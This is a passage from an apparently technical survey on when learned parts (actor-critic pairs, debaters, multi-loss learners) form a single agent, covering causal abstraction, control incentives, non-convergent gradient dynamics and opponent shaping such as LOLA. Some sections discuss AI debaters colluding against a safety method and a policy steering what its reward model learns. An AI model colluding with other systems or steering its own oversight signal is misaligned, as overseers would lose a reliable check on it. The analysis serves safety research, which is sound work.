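Jørgensen and colleagues extend the check to mechanised graphs, which have a node for each rule as well as for each variable. An intervention can now change a rule, such as how the levers are wired, and the learned parts then adapt. The two models must have the same set of equilibria after the intervention. For example, suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. There are three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite with probability two thirds. A simple model that predicted only the opera equilibrium would fail the check.

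In a *strong* abstraction, every possible setting of the simple model's rules also has a counterpart in the detailed model, so the simple model describes only situations the real system could be in.

### What counts as an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues base their definition of an agent on the *rationality relation* from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). For each situation, this relation lists the decision rules that a rational agent might adopt. Under best-response rationality, the list contains every best response to the other mechanisms. A mechanism is an *agent* with a given utility if the rule it adopts is on the list in every situation. For example, if the critic predicts more reward for action 1 than for action 0, the actor's list contains only the rule "choose 1". If the predictions are equal, the list contains both choices.

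Almost anything counts as an agent under this definition. If the utility is constant, every rule is optimal, so even the rock that blocks a pipe is an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this because such a description leads to no false predictions, but it leads to no useful ones either. They therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least two situations. The rock doesn't qualify because it never changes its behaviour.

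The requirement is still weak. A mechanism that changed its behaviour erratically would meet it, because each of its rules would be optimal under a constant utility. Calling a system an agent is informative only if the stated utility excludes some behaviour the system might otherwise have shown. In the actor-critic case the utility is the reward, which excludes a great deal.

Only a mechanism can be an agent under this definition, so the modeller must first decide which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the same assumption in the work of Kenton and colleagues. The mouse-on-the-ice example has the same causal structure whether or not the modeller includes mechanism nodes, but the discovery algorithm finds an agent in only one version.

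### The actor-critic pair as one agent

Suppose an actor can choose action 0 or action 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9. Only state 1 brings a reward, which is always 1. The critic learns to predict 0.2 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1, and the actor picks action 1.

If the two probabilities are then swapped, a frozen critic still predicts (0.2, 0.9), so the actor still picks action 1, which now brings a reward only 20% of the time. If the critic is refitted instead, it learns (0.9, 0.2) and the actor picks action 0. In the second case, the actor has adapted to a change in the environment that does not appear in its own objective.

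The one-agent model is the coarser diagram of action, state and reward. Its agent picks whichever action brings more reward on average. The table compares this agent's choices with those of the pair of learned parts.

| Situation | Critic's predictions | Pair's choice | One-agent model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities swapped, critic refitted | 0.9, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
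| Reward moved to state 0, critic refitted | 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities swapped, critic frozen | 0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all probabilities, provided the critic adapts. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r_0 and r_1 be the probabilities of a reward in each state. An accurate critic predicts

Q(a) = (1 − s_a) × r_0 + s_a × r_1

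The right-hand side is also the average reward from action a. The actor compares Q(0) with Q(1), and the single agent compares the two average rewards, so they compare the same numbers. This is the core of Proposition 17, which states that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair and that the agent in that model plays a best response with reward as its utility.

The path test now identifies a control incentive that the critic-only diagram did not show. The expected reward is 0.9 in the original situation, but it would be 0.2 if the state took the value it would have had under action 0. Because these values differ, the pair has a control incentive on the state.

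The last row of the table is consistent with Proposition 17, because freezing the critic is not a permitted intervention. The proof translates changes to the action, state and reward rules, and the simple model has nothing that corresponds to a change in the critic. The proposition therefore describes a pair whose critic keeps learning. It does not justify treating a policy and a frozen reward model as one agent, since a frozen reward model would not pass changes in people's preferences on to the policy.

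The proof also assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate for both actions. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes, so any prediction for the other action is an equally good response. Jørgensen and colleagues choose the accurate one, which leaves a single equilibrium.

Without exploration, a real pair may get stuck, as in the lever example. After the swap, the critic's prediction for action 1 falls towards 0.2 but never below its old prediction for action 0, so the pair keeps earning 0.2 when it could earn 0.9. The single agent in the simple model would switch. The proposition holds for pairs that explore enough to correct the critic's predictions for both actions.

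### Ruling out a higher-level agent

Safety researchers may want to prove the opposite, that a group does *not* form an agent. Debate, for example, is a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and its guarantees could fail if the debaters colluded. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could provide assurance against collusion, and offer Proposition 16 as a simple first result.

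The proposition concerns one variable in the high-level model, which may stand for several parts of the detailed model. It states that this variable is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The high-level model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The mechanisms of the parts it stands for never respond to changes in other mechanisms.
- Translating the variable's direct causes into the high-level model loses no information about them.

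The proof compares any two situations in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, each situation has a counterpart in the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both counterparts, and the translation preserves what they observe, so the high-level variable must respond to its inputs in the same way in both situations. A non-trivial agent would sometimes respond differently.

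The result fails without the condition about lost information. For example, an alarm might ring whenever the left-hand window of a house is open, while a high-level model records only how many windows are open. If only the left window is open, the count is 1 and the alarm rings. If only the right window is open, the count is still 1 but the alarm is silent. In the high-level model, the alarm seems to have changed its rule, although its wiring is the same.

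The condition that mechanisms never respond to one another is much more restrictive. Even the two-action actor-critic pair fails it, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's. Most groups with a part that is still learning will fail it too, and the proposition then supports no conclusion either way.

Proposition 16 works best for groups of parts with fixed rules, such as the ordinary thermostats in a building. A group of frozen neural networks may also qualify, but only if we are asking how those particular networks behave. Control-seeking concerns what the networks would have become under different training, in which their parameters would have responded to one another. The proposition therefore offers little reassurance about debaters that developers train against each other. Jørgensen and colleagues call a more complete theory of when agency emerges an important direction for future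 work.

### Shared goals are not enough

An actor and a critic can form one agent despite having different goals, while two parts with the same goal may fail to form one. In a counterexample from Jørgensen and colleagues, two parts each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

Suppose both parts choose 0. If either switches to 1 on its own, the payoff falls from 1 to 0, so neither gains by switching. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, although both would get a higher payoff in the other equilibrium, where they choose 1. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The detailed model has two equilibria and the one-agent model has one, so the abstraction is not valid.

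The discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues merges agents that share a utility, and the counterexample shows that this can lead to wrong predictions. A developer who merged the two parts would predict a payoff of 2, but the real pair might stay at 1 indefinitely.

The result changes if the parts use *first-mover rationality*. A first mover chooses as if the other parts will see its choice and play their best responses to it. This requires beliefs about which other parts are agents and what they want. In the example, a first mover expects the other part to match its choice, giving a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1, so it chooses 1. If both parts reason this way with accurate beliefs, they behave exactly like a single agent that controls both choices.

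A leader in a Stackelberg game reasons this way, except that here both parts act as leaders at once. That can go wrong if two outcomes are tied. Suppose both parts choosing 0 also gave a reward of 2. One part could pick 0 and the other 1, each expecting the other to follow, and both would get nothing. In such games, the parts also need a shared way of choosing between equally good outcomes.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in people. *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning* describes the theory of team reasoning, in which people sometimes ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. Someone who asks what "we" should do sees at once that both players should choose 1. This changes who counts as the decision-maker but not the payoffs.

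To tell whether two learned parts form one agent, a developer needs to know both their objectives and how each part takes the other into account. Ordinary training updates each part as if the other were fixed, so it is closer to best-response than to first-mover rationality.

### Collective agency by degrees

A one-agent model may be slightly wrong and still useful. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the theory to simple models that lose some precision. Jørgensen and colleagues use this idea in a simulation of five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to measure how well a one-agent model fits a group.

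Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d are numbers that differ between citizens. The interventions reduce a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form but its own numbers A, B and D.

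Jørgensen and colleagues compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote, and under random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline in the table ignores the interventions and always predicts the original pollution levels, averaged over possible dictators for the random dictator rule.

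| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that treating countries as agents works well under the first two rules and badly under the third. This supports the idea that collective agency comes in degrees, but the percentages do not measure it directly.

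Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the one-agent model is exact. Ignoring world pollution, suppose a country has two citizens with utilities 4q − q² and 2q − q². Their total utility, 6q − 2q², is highest at q = 1.5. If a tax lowers the first citizen's benefit from 4 to 3, the total becomes 5q − 2q² and the best level falls to 1.25. A single agent with A = 5 and B = 2 would choose the same level. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from estimating the model's numbers and is not evidence of how unified the countries are.

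In the random-dictator case, each country behaves exactly like an agent in any one vote, because it acts on its dictator's preferences. But the next vote may have a different dictator with different preferences, so the country has no stable goal that would let someone predict its behaviour before the draw.

Another difficulty is the translation between the two models. A neural network with four hidden layers takes the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences and outputs a number α = A/B for each country. The country's pollution in the simple model is then

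q = α/2 − δ × Q

where δ = D/B. Given δ, some value of α will fit any level of pollution at all. For example, if δ is 0.1, the country's pollution is 2 and the world total is 10, then α = 6 fits perfectly. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore reproduce any outcome that depends predictably on the interventions, even if the countries had no goals. The low error for median voting shows that the results of the votes are predictable, which is weaker evidence than it may appear to be. It would be stronger if each country's α could depend only on the preferences of its own citizens.

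Beckers and Halpern show that a freely chosen translation of interventions can hide real differences between models. In one of their examples, two models count as valid versions of each other even though one variable causes another in the first model and the two variables are independent in the second. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. The paper also reports a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random, untrained parameters.

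Jørgensen and colleagues set few general limits on how interventions can be translated, because they think further limits should depend on the context. Their actor-critic proof does not need further limits, since each action, state and reward rule translates to itself. This makes the proof much better evidence of a collective agent than the simulation, which they present as a theoretical illustration and proof of concept.

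A different approach measures how a group's members depend on one another. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or the other guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl looked for *synergy*, information that the agents' behaviour carries jointly but no agent's behaviour carries alone. Finding synergy can show that a group is more than a collection of individuals. But it does not identify a utility for the group, so a developer cannot use it to predict which variables the group would try to control.

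### Equilibrium without learning

Jørgensen and colleagues state that their models describe equilibria and do not naturally support an analysis of learning. One advantage is that the results apply whatever algorithm the parts used to reach equilibrium. They also suggest replacing exact best responses with approximate ones, or with gradient-based rules, to match real learners more closely. But the models would still describe only where learning ends, so they would not cover systems that never settle.

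Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an equilibrium model can represent a linear process that unfolds over time if each step brings any two possible states closer together. For example, suppose a quantity x changes at each step to 0.5x + 1. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. The equation x = 0.5x + 1 also gives 2, so the equilibrium model is right about where the process ends. If the rule is −x + 1 instead, a quantity starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches 0.5, the solution of x = −x + 1.

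Even when learning eventually settles, the one-agent model can make wrong predictions until it does. After the probabilities are swapped, for example, the actor keeps choosing action 1 until the critic has caught up. If the environment changes faster than the critic can learn, the model could be wrong most of the time. If the parts cycle, as they can when each follows the gradient of its own loss, there may be no final behaviour for the model to predict.

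## What gradient learning does when each part has its own loss

Training on a single loss normally converges. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) gives the usual guarantee that gradient descent with small enough steps always ends at a point where the gradient is zero, provided that the loss is smooth and grows without limit as the parameters do, and that such points are isolated. The argument relies on every step lowering the loss until the gradient is zero.

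This argument fails when there are several losses. A step that lowers the actor's loss can raise the critic's, and the critic's next step can undo the actor's gain, so there may be no quantity that falls at every step. However, the incentive analyses by Kenton and colleagues and by Jørgensen and colleagues assume that training reaches an equilibrium.

### The combined gradient

Suppose one part adjusts a number x to lower its loss L₁, and another adjusts a number y to lower its loss L₂. Each part finds the slope of its own loss with respect to its own number. The two slopes together form the *combined gradient*:

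g = (∂L₁/∂x, ∂L₂/∂y)

In each round of training, x and y both move a small step against their slopes. If L₁ and L₂ were the same function L, g would be the ordinary gradient of L, and training would move the pair downhill on L. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) points out that when the losses differ, there is no reason to expect g to be the gradient of any single function.

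The *Jacobian* J, a table of second derivatives, settles the matter. It records how each slope responds to each number:

| | Response to x | Response to y |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of L₁ in x | ∂²L₁/∂x² | ∂²L₁/∂x∂y |
| Slope of L₂ in y | ∂²L₂/∂y∂x | ∂²L₂/∂y² |

The top-right and bottom-left entries are the cross effects, which measure how much changing one part's number changes the other part's slope. If both slopes came from a single function, the cross effects would be equal, because differentiating a function by x and then y gives the same result as differentiating by y and then x. So if the cross effects are unequal, g is not the gradient of any function.

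Any Jacobian splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S, in which the cross effects are equal, and an antisymmetric part A, in which they are opposite and the diagonal is zero. If the cross effects are 5 and 1, S has 3 in both places, and A has 2 and −2. A game is a *potential game* if A is zero everywhere and a *Hamiltonian game* if S is zero everywhere. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) analyses both kinds at length. Most games are a mixture of the two and are harder to analyse.

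### Potential games

In a constructed example, both parts have the loss L = x² + xy + y² − 3x − 3y. Both cross effects are 1. From x = y = 0, a gradient step with step size 0.1 moves both x and y to 0.3 and lowers the loss from 0 to −1.53. Training converges to x = y = 1, where the loss reaches its minimum of −3. A single agent with the objective L would converge to the same point.

The parts of a potential game may also have different losses, as long as g is the gradient of some function. This function, the *potential*, is an implicit shared objective, and it can exist even when the losses are exact opposites. For example, Letcher and colleagues give the losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), which have the potential x² − y². Neither part's number affects the slope the other follows, so the conflict doesn't affect how they learn.

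An implicit shared objective, or potential, doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that has a potential, but in which the parts move away from the equilibrium. In one version, the part that controls x has the loss 0.05x² − xy, and the part that controls y has the loss 0.05y² − xy. The point x = y = 0 is an equilibrium, because each part's best value is 0 when the other's is 0. But from x = y = 1, a step of size 0.1 moves both numbers to 1.09, and they keep growing by 9% a step. Each part's increase gives the other more to gain from increasing, and the potential has no minimum at which they would stop.

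### Hamiltonian games

A second constructed example gives one part the loss xy and the other −xy. The combined gradient is (y, −x), the cross effects are 1 and −1, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. In continuous time (infinitely small steps), x falls at a rate of y while y rises at a rate of x. A pair that starts at (1, 0) circles forever through (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0).

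Letcher and colleagues prove that every Hamiltonian game has a conserved quantity, half the squared length of the combined gradient. It is conserved because the opposite cross effects add equal and opposite amounts to its rate of change. In the example, the conserved quantity is (x² + y²)/2, so the pair stays at the same distance from the equilibrium. The combined gradient's length is also constant, so the parts never slow down.

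Hamiltonian games resemble physical systems that conserve energy, such as frictionless orbits. They need not be zero-sum. For example, the losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y do not add up to zero, but the pair (x, y) still circles the point (a, b).

Real training takes steps of finite size. A step of 0.1 changes x to x − 0.1y and y to y + 0.1x, and the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

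The squared distance therefore grows by 1% per step, and the pair spirals outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With steps of 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and increases the squared distance by 87%. With steps of 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and increases it by 6.5%.

Other ways of updating the parts give different results with the same losses. If the parts take turns, as the generator and discriminator did in Goodfellow and colleagues' original experiments, the pair stays close to its circle. *Extragradient* methods take a trial step, compute the combined gradient there, then apply it from the original position. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the effect of this correction for the same two losses. The table compares all three methods from a starting point of (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the equilibrium.

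| Update method, step size 0.1 | Distance after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Both parts at once | 3.83 |
| Parts take turns | Between 1.35 and 1.41 |
| Extragradient | 0.52 |

No influence diagram of the pair would distinguish these cases, because the variables and the losses are the same in all three.

Large models usually train on random batches of data, so their gradients are noisy, which makes the correction less reliable. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026), the final parameters of ordinary extragradient training may fail to converge under this noise, even in games as simple as this one. Modified versions that train on a slightly perturbed problem do converge, but slowly. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many steps. The guarantee also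 requires each part's loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in its own parameters, and neural network losses generally are not.

### A miniature actor-critic pair

The third constructed example lies between the two pure cases. An actor chooses an amount of effort a, which earns a reward of r per unit and costs a²/2. The true objective is therefore ra − a²/2. The actor does not know r and relies on the critic's estimate q:

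- Actor's loss: a²/2 − qa
- Critic's loss: (q − r)²/2

Neither loss is the true objective. The actor's loss leaves out the real reward, and the critic's leaves out the effort and its cost.

The combined gradient is (a − q, q − r). The critic's estimate affects the actor's slope, but the actor's effort does not affect the critic's slope, so the cross effects are −1 and 0. Because these differ, no single function has this combined gradient. Giving the parts different learning rates would not change this, because it would multiply each cross effect by a positive number, leaving one negative and the other 0.

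The pair still settles. The critic's estimate moves towards r whatever the actor does, and the actor's effort follows the estimate. If r is 3 and both numbers start at 0, then after 50 steps of size 0.1, q is about 2.98 and a is about 2.90. The only resting point is a = q = r, and an effort of r maximises ra − a²/2. If r were 5 instead, the retrained pair would settle at an effort of 5, again the best choice, so the pair adapts as the counterfactual test for control-seeking requires.

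The true objective sometimes gets worse during learning, even though the pair ends at its maximum. If r is 3 and the actor makes the best effort of 3, but the critic's estimate is 5, then the next step raises the effort to 3.2 and lowers the true objective from 4.5 to 4.48. Learning can therefore produce a goal-directed result without an implicit shared objective along the way, so a developer can't conclude that a system lacks a goal just because it is not a potential game.

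The example leaves out exploration because this critic learns r directly. If the actor's choices determine the critic's data, as in the lever example, both cross effects can be nonzero, and the actor and critic can get stuck.

A programmer can also make several objectives look like one by writing them as a single loss. Machine-learning libraries include a *stop-gradient* operation, which treats a quantity as a constant when the program computes slopes. A programmer could train the miniature pair on the single formula a²/2 − qa + (q − r)²/2, with a stop-gradient on q in the middle term, and get the same updates as with two separate losses. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a single formula with stop-gradients can produce any smooth pattern of updates, so a program with one loss may still have several objectives.

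They also test "half a game", which has the same one-way structure as the miniature pair. One player ignores the other and moves towards 0, and the other player follows. With small steps and a little noise, the game converged when both players had the same learning rate. When they cut the independent player's learning rate to an eighth, the follower was still drawn to the equilibrium but did not stay there for long. The follower's best response is the independent player's number divided by a small constant, which magnifies small errors. If the constant is 0.01, an error of 0.01 moves the best response by 1. A real actor that reacts strongly to its critic could be similarly unstable, even if the pair has a good equilibrium.

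### Smooth markets

Balduzzi and colleagues looked for a type of game in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of its parts. In a *smooth market*, each part's loss has a term that depends only on its own parameters, plus a term for each exchange with another part. These exchanges are zero-sum. Examples include generators and discriminators with opposite losses, models that train against adversarial inputs, and game-playing agents that train against one another.

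The exchanges have equal and opposite cross effects, so they appear only in the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. The symmetric part contains only the effects of each part on its own slope. For example, suppose the losses are 0.05x² − xy and 0.05y² + xy. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

(−0.1x² + xy) + (−0.1y² − xy) = −0.1 × (x² + y²)

The exchange terms cancel, leaving the sum of what each part would contribute alone. Both contributions are negative, so the pair spirals inwards. Balduzzi and colleagues call games with this additive property *legible*. Their general result uses the squared lengths of the parts' gradients instead of the distance from equilibrium, because a complicated game may have no single equilibrium.

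They prove several results about smooth markets in continuous time:

- A resting point is stable if and only if it is a local equilibrium, where no part can gain by making a small change on its own.
- Every stable resting point attracts all sufficiently close starting points, whatever the parts' learning rates.
- If every part's loss is strictly convex in its own parameters, training converges to an equilibrium.
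- If every part has diminishing returns once its parameters are large enough, the parameters stay within bounds.

The runaway growth in their potential game is therefore impossible in a smooth market with diminishing returns. But the researchers warn that finite steps need more careful analysis. With steps of size 0.1, the example above still converges, and its squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step. If the coefficients of x² and y² are 0.005 instead of 0.05, the squared distance grows by 0.8% per step.

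The results do not cover the miniature actor-critic pair, because its cross effects, −1 and 0, are not equal and opposite. Legibility does not identify a goal either. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the parts of a smooth market do not, in general, optimise any shared function. A developer can add up the members' contributions to find out whether the system will settle, but not which variables it will act to control.

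### Games with nowhere to settle

Even a smooth market can cycle forever. Letcher constructs a zero-sum game in which one part has the loss

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the other has −L₁. Both slopes are zero only at x = y = 0. But if y is 0, the first part's loss is −x²/2 + x⁴/4, which has a local peak at x = 0, so either direction is an improvement. The same is true of the other part. The game has no equilibrium in which each part uses one fixed setting.

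In continuous time, half the squared distance from the centre changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive at distances below 1 and negative at distances above about 1.41, so the pair moves outwards if it starts near the centre and inwards if it starts far away. It then circles in the ring between these two distances. Letcher proves that a wide range of existing training methods, including extragradient, almost always keep moving in this game if their learning rates are small enough.

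A more general theorem also covers methods not yet invented. Letcher calls an algorithm *reasonable* if it stops only where the combined gradient is zero and avoids points where every part's loss is at a strict maximum. The theorem concerns a smooth market with two parts. Both losses grow without limit as the parameters do, and the only point with zero gradient is a strict maximum for both parts. On this market, every reasonable algorithm must either cycle or drive both losses to infinity. Letcher ran existing methods on it 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.01, and all the runs cycled.

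Adding an equilibrium does not necessarily help. Letcher reshapes a small region around the peak into a stable minimum and leaves the rest of the market unchanged. The region can be arbitrarily small, so for any fixed way of choosing the starting parameters, the probability of missing the minimum can be arbitrarily close to 1. Letcher also proves that in the two games without a minimum, no measure of progress exists for any reasonable algorithm that stays within bounds. For the miniature actor-critic pair, the distance from its resting point is such a measure, although neither part is trained to reduce it.

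Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that standard methods for zero-sum games can also be drawn, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to regions that contain no zero-gradient point. They find such regions in simple two-parameter games. So if training stays in one region for a long time, a developer can't conclude that the parts have reached an equilibrium.

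For a single complicated loss, gradient methods can find a point with almost zero gradient reasonably quickly. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that no efficient method of this kind exists for zero-sum games in general when neither part's loss has a convenient shape. The number of loss evaluations required grows exponentially in the worst case.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) identifies an obstacle to stable learning that unlimited computing power would not remove. In the paper's game, two parts each set three numbers between 0 and 1, and each part's loss is only quadratic. The local equilibria form a closed loop with six edges, plus one separate point. The paper proves that no continuous, deterministic learning rule can leave every one of these equilibria in place and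 also make the whole set attract every starting point stably. The reason is geometric, much as a rubber disc cannot be squeezed onto its rim without tearing if every point of the rim has to stay where it is. Neither adding momentum nor slightly changing the losses removes the obstacle.

This theorem does not apply to random methods or to rules that always head for one chosen equilibrium. A rule of the second kind would be enough for an incentive analysis, which needs only the equilibrium that training actually reaches. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe such a rule for games with finite lists of strategies. The rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but computing the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Their conjecture, which is still open, is that every rule that always converges has steps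 that are hard to compute, unless finding equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

Ordinary training faces a further limit because each part learns without using the other parts' losses. Garrido-Merchán describes a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell about learning rules in which each player responds to its own payoffs and the others' behaviour, but not to the others' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic, memoryless rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game. Some rules that combine memory with randomness do converge in games that have an equilibrium without random strategies.

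All these results concern worst cases. Letcher leaves open whether cycles arise in large practical systems such as generative adversarial networks, which may have equilibria that training reaches from most starting points. The theorems show that a developer cannot assume convergence in general, but not how often real training fails to converge.

### Incentive analysis away from equilibrium

If the parts never reach equilibrium, an analysis of their incentives at equilibrium can miss the ones they respond to during training. In the circling example with losses xy and −xy, if a developer tests the first part while holding y at its equilibrium value of 0, that part's loss is 0 whatever the value of x, so it has no control incentive. But y is almost never 0 on the circle, so during training the first part almost always has an incentive to change x. When y is 1, for example, reducing x by 1 reduces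 the first part's loss by 1.

Cycling also complicates the counterfactual test for control-seeking. Suppose the pair starts at (1, 0) and circles (0, 0), so that x varies between −1 and 1. The developer then changes the losses to x(y − 1) and −(x − 2)y and retrains from the same starting point. The pair now circles (2, 1), and x varies between about 0.59 and 3.41. If the developer compares one snapshot from each run, x could be 0.8 in both, and the pair would seem not to have adapted. The average of x over a whole lap shows the difference, because it rises from 0 to 2.

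Players' average behaviour can be close to equilibrium even when their behaviour at any given moment is not. Garrido-Merchán simulates matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player chooses heads or tails, with players who always choose the best response to the other's past choices. After 20,000 rounds, each player has chosen heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But each player's choice is fixed at any given moment, and an opponent who knew it could win every time. Developers usually deploy a model from a single point in training, so an analysis of the average over training may not describe that model.

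A cycle can be predictable. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who learn in this way spiral away from the only equilibrium and into a repeating sequence of six outcomes. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient test for whether a particular cycle in a finite game is stable under two standard learning rules. It also describes earlier work on a family of three-player games in which the payoffs on a stable cycle can be arbitrarily higher than those at the equilibrium, so an equilibrium analysis would badly underestimate what these learners achieve. In principle, an incentive analysis could describe behaviour over the whole cycle instead, but this test requires a list of strategies, which nobody can produce for a large neural network.

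A system's training curves may not reveal that it is cycling. In another of Garrido-Merchán's simulations, two players learn rock-paper-scissors by shifting probability towards moves that have done well. Over 2,000 steps, a measure of their distance from the equilibrium rises from 0.036 to 1.202, while their returns stay at zero. A developer who looked only at the returns would think learning had finished. It is safer to compare snapshots from different times directly, or to train a new opponent against the current one and see how much it can gain.

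## How one part can come to steer what another part learns

Ordinary gradient training updates each part as if the others were fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only if the others are frozen. A part trained this way still affects what the others learn, but only incidentally, because its updates don't depend on that effect.

A different update rule can change this, for example by taking the gradient through another part's response or by scoring a part on results that arrive after the other part has learned. The network itself doesn't need to plan ahead or contain a model of the other part.

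### The steering term

Suppose a leader controls a number θ and tries to raise its utility U(θ, φ). A follower reacts by setting φ to its best response, φ*(θ). A small change in θ affects the leader's utility directly, and also indirectly by moving the follower. The chain rule adds the two effects:

dU/dθ = ∂U/∂θ + ∂U/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which treats φ as a constant. The second is the *steering term*, the product of how strongly φ affects the leader's objective and how much the follower's response changes when θ changes.

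If the follower minimises a smooth loss L, its slope ∂L/∂φ is zero at the best response and must stay zero as θ changes. This gives the rate of response:

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂θ∂φ) / (∂²L/∂φ²)

The numerator is one of the cross effects in the Jacobian, so a leader can steer only a follower whose slope depends on θ. In the miniature actor-critic pair, for example, the critic's slope does not depend on the actor's effort, so the actor has no steering term under any update rule. A policy in iterative RLHF has a steering term because the reward model learns from the policy's answers.

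In a constructed example, the leader maximises φθ − θ²/2 for θ between 0 and 1. The follower's loss is (φ − 0.75θ)²/2, so its best response is φ = 0.75θ. Once the follower has responded, the leader's gradients are:

- Ordinary gradient: φ − θ = −0.25θ
- Steering term: θ × 0.75 = 0.75θ
- Total gradient: +0.5θ

If θ starts at 0.4, a leader that ignores the follower's response lowers θ towards 0, where the leader's utility is 0. If the leader takes the response into account, it raises θ to 1, the follower sets φ to 0.75, and the leader's utility is 0.25.

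Only the second leader seeks control over the follower. A tester can check this by fixing φ at the value it had reached, so that θ no longer affects it, and retraining the leader. The first leader's θ stays at 0. For the second leader, φ is fixed at 0.75, so the gradient is 0.75 − θ and θ falls from 1 to 0.75. Its θ had been higher before because a higher θ kept φ high.

### Opponent shaping

Researchers sometimes add steering terms deliberately, which they call *opponent shaping*, although the other learner need not be an adversary. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an algorithm known as LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent will take one gradient step of size η to raise its own utility V, and it maximises its own utility after that step. This adds the following term to its ordinary gradient:

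η × ∂U/∂φ × ∂²V/∂θ∂φ

In the constructed example, the term equals 0.75ηθ. If η is 0.1, the total gradient is −0.175θ, so the leader still lowers θ. The total becomes positive only if η is above 1/3, so looking one small step ahead may not be enough to change the outcome.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that *LOQA* (2024) describes, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly learned to defect and received about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner when the two played each other.

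The policies in this experiment specified only how likely an agent was to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. Only the update rule accounted for how the other agent would learn, and in its basic form it needed access to the other agent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the other agent's policy from that agent's behaviour.

LOLA's assumption about the other agent is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA agents may also move away from a stable point where ordinary learners would settle, because the steering term can be nonzero there. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) notes that LOLA leaves out the part of the gradient that reflects how θ affects how much the other agent's step matters.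 Restoring this part is central to the paper's more stable method.

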